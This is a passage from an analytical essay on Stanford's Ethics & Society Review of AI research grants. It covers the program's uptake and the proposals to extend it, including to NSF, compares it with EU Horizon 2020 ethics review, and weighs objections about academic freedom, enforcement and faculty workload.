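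*Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students’ priorities* has a somewhat stronger design. Its researchers surveyed alumni of an ethics course at Virginia Tech and students there who had not taken it. The students had chosen whether to enroll, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A funder could avoid that problem by applying the ESR to a randomly chosen half of its grants. Outsiders could then compare the research plans without knowing which ones the panel had reviewed.

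The program's later documents do not report a study of this kind or a second survey. On its *Ethics & Society Review* page, Stanford says it is "always evaluating" whether the process helps, then gives the first-year results. Participants in a dialogue that the Rockefeller Foundation summarized cited the ESR's evaluations as an example of the rigor that new institutions need. By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals. In its letter to the National Science Foundation that month, Stanford HAI wrote that the process influences researchers' future projects as well as their current ones, but the new figures it gave were counts of the risks in proposals.

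## Proposals for wider use, and the objections to them

The first-year results encouraged the ESR's designers to plan for a much larger program. Bernstein and colleagues reported interest from researchers in elections, bioengineering, data science and sustainability. They hoped other universities would copy the process, and promised to share the applicants' instructions, the panel's procedures and rubrics, and example cases. They also wondered whether a professional society such as the Association for Computing Machinery might adopt the ESR. The association had a code of ethics but, in their view, few processes to go with it.

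Company researchers do not usually apply for grants, so companies would need another way to require ethics review. Bernstein and colleagues suggested tying review to staff positions, so that a team might have to discuss the risks of its work before it could hire an intern or a full-time employee. They thought companies would want such a process to protect their reputations and to get ahead of regulation. Those motives are weaker for harms that a whole industry causes together, such as lower wages, than for harms the public could trace to one company.

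A bigger program would also need more readers. Magnus told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. The designers proposed that staff, postdocs or graduate students read everything first and send only the riskier proposals to the faculty. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that this could cut the number of proposals the faculty read by about half. The other applicants would still get written comments and could ask to talk to a faculty member. The designers also wanted to use annual grant reports to find out whether a project had changed enough to need another conversation.

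James Landay, the HAI associate director who had agreed to the pilot, told Stanford HAI in 2021 that he expected some version of the model to "start to become the norm in AI development".

### What happened after the first year

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, for projects worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI's letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF). That is roughly 32 proposals a year over five years, compared with 41 in the first year. The program had not grown to the size for which its designers had planned triage. Stanford University's web page does list two staff panelists alongside the faculty panel for 2021–22, without describing their role.

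The ESR also extended slightly beyond HAI's own grants. In 2022, Wu Tsai Neuro and Stanford HAI required an ESR statement in a joint call for research on AI and neuroscience. The Stanford Daily reported that researchers had asked the ESR to look at projects outside the formal grant process, and that Quinn Waeiss had included a mock review in a computer science course on designing for AI.

There is little evidence of adoption outside Stanford. *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023), a brochure from the Stanford Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub, which houses the ESR, claims that several major technology companies were using the process as a model. It does not name them, so outsiders cannot check whether any company project has ever had to wait for a panel. It also says that the European Commission's Ethics Service was working with Stanford to learn about the process. *Ten simple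 rules for building and maintaining a responsible data science workflow* only cites the Stanford pilot as an example of reflection early in a project. There appears to be no public record of another university running an ESR.

HAI itself still applies the requirement to seed grants. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for about 25 projects of up to $75,000 each, reserves one of the proposal's three pages for the ESR statement and lists the ESR's recommendations among seven selection criteria, next to novelty and intellectual merit. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* did the same. In the first year, HAI finished its merit review before the panel saw any proposals, but these calls do not give the order of the two reviews. HAI may only be telling applicants that it considers the ESR's advice before making a final decision. If it now weighs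 that advice together with merit, it has moved toward the combined score that one engineer interviewed in the first year feared.

It is less clear whether HAI still requires the review for its large grants. Finalists for the 2024 Hoffman-Yee grants went through the ESR (Stanford HAI, 2024). In *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, Stanford HAI asks teams about "risks and payoffs" in their letters of intent, but does not mention the ESR there or in the selection criteria. HAI set out the requirements for full proposals separately, so this omission does not show that it dropped the review. The stakes are higher than for seed grants because a winning team can receive up to $2.5 million over three years.

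HAI also funds some work under a lighter ethics requirement. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, issued in 2026 with the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford, asks for an ethics statement of one to three paragraphs. The two institutions say they will review proposals for merit and fit with the call, and do not mention an ethics panel. One of their suggested topics is using AI to monitor sanctions evasion, terrorist threats and illicit nuclear activities. A government could use such tools against its own citizens, so an ethics panel would probably have had questions about work in this program.

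### The proposal to the National Science Foundation

The most ambitious attempt to spread the idea was the November 2024 letter. Under a section of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, NSF, a major federal funder of research, had asked for public comment on how to bring ethical and social considerations into its grantmaking. NSF had already funded part of the work on the ESR through a research grant.

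NSF applicants must already describe the "broader impacts" of their work, which in practice means its benefits to society. In its letter, Stanford HAI proposed that they describe possible harms in the same place. NSF could add the opposites of the benefits it already lists, such as damage to people's well-being or to trust in science. It could then recruit one or two extra panel reviewers to focus on these effects. Three new criteria would guide them: the project's potential to harm society, whether its plan included a way to evaluate harms, and how well qualified the team was to assess and reduce them.

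The letter recommends this because it would be cheaper than a separate panel. But under the NSF proposal, reviewers would judge harm as part of merit instead of leaving it to a later panel, and the letter does not call for a round of replies. While a Stanford applicant who admits to a serious risk can expect some extra correspondence, an NSF applicant who did so might lose the grant to a rival who had kept quiet. The second and third criteria would make this less likely, because they reward a good plan. Even so, the Stanford survey is weak evidence of how candid applicants would be in an open competition.

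### How the European Union reviews ethics at scale

The European Union has tied research funding to ethics review on a far larger scale. Under Horizon 2020, its research program for 2014 to 2020, every applicant filled in an ethics checklist, and anyone who declared an issue had to explain it. The ethics review came after the scientific evaluation and covered only proposals in line for funding, much as at Stanford.

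Buljan and colleagues, who found that experts noticed many more issues than applicants did, also describe how the system worked. At least two independent experts screened a proposal. Proposals that raised serious or complex issues went on to a fuller assessment, as did all work with human embryos or embryonic stem cells. At the European Research Council (ERC), one of the program's main funders, staff first checked whether proposals with no obvious issue needed screening. This resembles the triage the ESR's designers had in mind.

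Between 2016 and 2019, 8,482 proposals in three European grant schemes reached the main list for funding, and 4,936 of them (58 percent) received ethics clearance only on conditions. The equivalent figure for the ESR's first year is the 39 percent of projects that had to respond to the panel. Outright rejection on ethics grounds was very rare in Europe too.

The European reviewers had more control over researchers after the award than the ESR has. They could set requirements that a team had to meet by a given date during the project, and for 9 percent of proposals these included appointing an independent ethics adviser. In the two training and fellowship schemes, more than 99 percent of requirements were due after the grant agreement was signed, compared with 26 percent for ERC grants. Researchers make promises to the ESR before it releases the money, but its instructions to applicants set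 no date by which they must show that they kept them.

Horizon 2020 is a less useful precedent for the subject matter of the ESR's reviews, because many of the issues it covered lie outside the ESR's remit. Its checklist included dual use and misuse but had no heading for lost jobs or for a product that serves some groups worse than others, so an applicant would have had to put these under "other". Horizon 2020 shows that a funder can run ethics review for thousands of projects, but judging a technology's effects on society may take more time per project because reviewers have fewer settled rules to apply.

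### Academic freedom and political disagreement

Published criticism of the ESR itself is hard to find. The ESR's designers raised several of the main objections, and others come from the researchers they interviewed or from wider arguments about research oversight.

One objection is that the review could limit academic freedom. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers who dislike the process can look for money elsewhere. That is a fair answer for a $75,000 grant from one institute, but it gets weaker as more funders adopt the model, which is what the designers want. If NSF adopted it, scientists in some fields would have few other places to go. Bernstein and colleagues recognized this difficulty and proposed that the ESR publish the principles it applies, so that researchers could predict what a panel would ask and object if it went further. But they also conceded that they had not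 settled how much mitigation is enough, which a researcher whose grant was in doubt would want to know.

Levi gave another answer when she told Stanford HAI that the ESR raises questions and leaves the decisions to the researcher. This is true of projects the panel ends up supporting, but it would not be true of one that HAI refused to fund on the panel's advice.

Elisa Hurley, who suggested revisiting the whole framework of research oversight when she wrote as PRIM&R's executive director, thinks academic freedom is compatible with much wider review. She acknowledged that people have always been able to misuse research, and that society has mostly tolerated this so that scientists could ask the questions they wanted. She said AI makes the problem more pressing because a system trained on data from an unequal society will tend to reproduce the inequality, and because people often cannot see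 how the system reaches its decisions, which makes errors hard to find and correct.

Those reasons apply to AI in particular, so they cannot justify reviewing all research. For that, Hurley relied on a broader argument about a social contract, in which research uses public money and goodwill and the public expects work that serves the common good in return. She thought it reasonable to ask all scientists to consider what their findings may lead to and to take some responsibility for it. As an example, she cited the gunman who murdered ten Black people in a Buffalo grocery store in 2022 and used genetics research to justify his racism.

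Hurley makes a good case for asking the questions, but she does not show that a panel should be able to withhold money over the answers. That would be harder to defend, as the Buffalo case illustrates, because a geneticist can explain findings carefully and warn against misreadings but cannot stop a murderer from misusing a paper. Hurley left open whether to change the federal rules for IRBs or set up separate bodies like Stanford's.

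People also disagree about what counts as harm. A commenter on Hurley's post recalled a discussion at a PRIM&R meeting that suggested some IRB staff would consider research harmful if it could support gun control. Others would think it harmful to block the same research. The commenter saw no clear basis for resolving such conflicts but did not think this was a reason to ignore the effects of research.

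Bernstein and colleagues answer that the panel should be a cross-section of respected faculty, so that even a frustrated applicant can see that reputable people made the decision. This helps against complaints that the panel was careless or ignorant of the field, but does little against political complaints, because professors at one university may share assumptions that much of the public rejects. Bernstein and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not yet involved community representatives in designing the process.

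The danger is greater at a government agency. *Whiplash*, an article on politics in research funding, argues that review should focus on merit and stay neutral about topics. It criticizes both the ideological priorities that funders had built into their programs and the blunt measures used to reverse them. This argument is relevant to the NSF proposal, although the article is not about the ESR. If harm to society became a criterion for federal grants, each new administration could try to redefine harm. The ESR's practice of asking for mitigation gives some protection. Panelists who dislike a gun-policy study can ask how its results might mislead people without agreeing on whether gun control is good. Giving panels the power to reject projects, which many of the surveyed researchers favored, would remove much of that protection.

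### Missed harms and weak enforcement

Some projects will pass review and do damage later. Bernstein and colleagues imagine a panel approving an algorithm that decides which patients to treat first, and someone later discovering that it is biased against a racial group. They say the ESR "will not be an oracle", and suggest that it might publish a short statement acknowledging the problem and consider how to do better. It is reasonable not to expect perfect foresight, but the proposed response depends on someone else finding the harm and would do nothing for the patients.

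A better response would be to review projects again after they end, as Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*. They argued that approval before a project begins is not enough, partly because some researchers treat it as a box to tick. HAI could use the final report that seed-grant recipients must already file within 30 days of the end of the project. Under the 2026 call, recipients must cover their findings, impact, future plans and publications, but not whether they kept the commitments in their ESR statements. One more paragraph would show whether a team had, for instance, tested its model on the groups it promised to include. The report would come too early to reveal most harms to society, since few products reach the public within a month of the end of a one-year grant.

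The lack of follow-up adds to the suspicion that such reviews are ethics washing, a show of concern that leaves the work unchanged. Bernstein and colleagues saw this danger and relied on the faculty to balance advice and pressure. They noted that the ESR can delay a grant or recommend against it, but this pressure lasts only until researchers receive their money.

It is also unclear how often the panel has recommended against a grant. Stanford HAI explained in its 2024 letter that when no feasible mitigation is sufficient, the ESR tells the team why the benefits do not outweigh the risks and informs the funder, but HAI did not say how many such cases there had been. Publishing the number each year would answer part of the objection without identifying anyone.

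Funders may be reluctant to take on more enforcement. In a law article on the National Institutes of Health, Bloomfield finds that science funders are more inclined than traditional regulators to encourage self-regulation. HAI has a similar incentive to stay on good terms with researchers, since it asks the people it funds to review later proposals.

AI has made it easier to complete an ESR statement without thinking through the ethics. In its 2025 seed call, HAI told applicants they were welcome to use AI to help write their proposals, which include the statement. Some of the benefit researchers reported in the first year came from the effort of writing. A language model can now produce a plausible page on bias and dual use in seconds, and the team may learn nothing from it. This strengthens the case for replacing written replies with short meetings, an option the designers considered, because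 researchers would have to give their own answers.

### The cost in faculty time

Meetings would add to a workload that was already the main obstacle to growth. At least two panelists read each proposal, so the first year required at least 82 readings, plus the panel meeting and the exchanges with 16 teams. A program with 400 proposals would require at least 800 readings. If triage removed half, the faculty would still have 400, nearly five times as many as in the first year. A program of that size would therefore need a much larger panel, or outside experts like those the EU used, in addition to triage.

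Triage could also remove some of the review's current benefits. In the first year, panelists raised new issues even on most of the seed projects they cleared without asking for a reply, and under triage the faculty would no longer see many such projects. Staff or graduate students might notice the same problems, especially if they had a list of common risks. Bernstein and colleagues could test this with little effort by having faculty and the triage reviewers read the same proposals and comparing what each group found.
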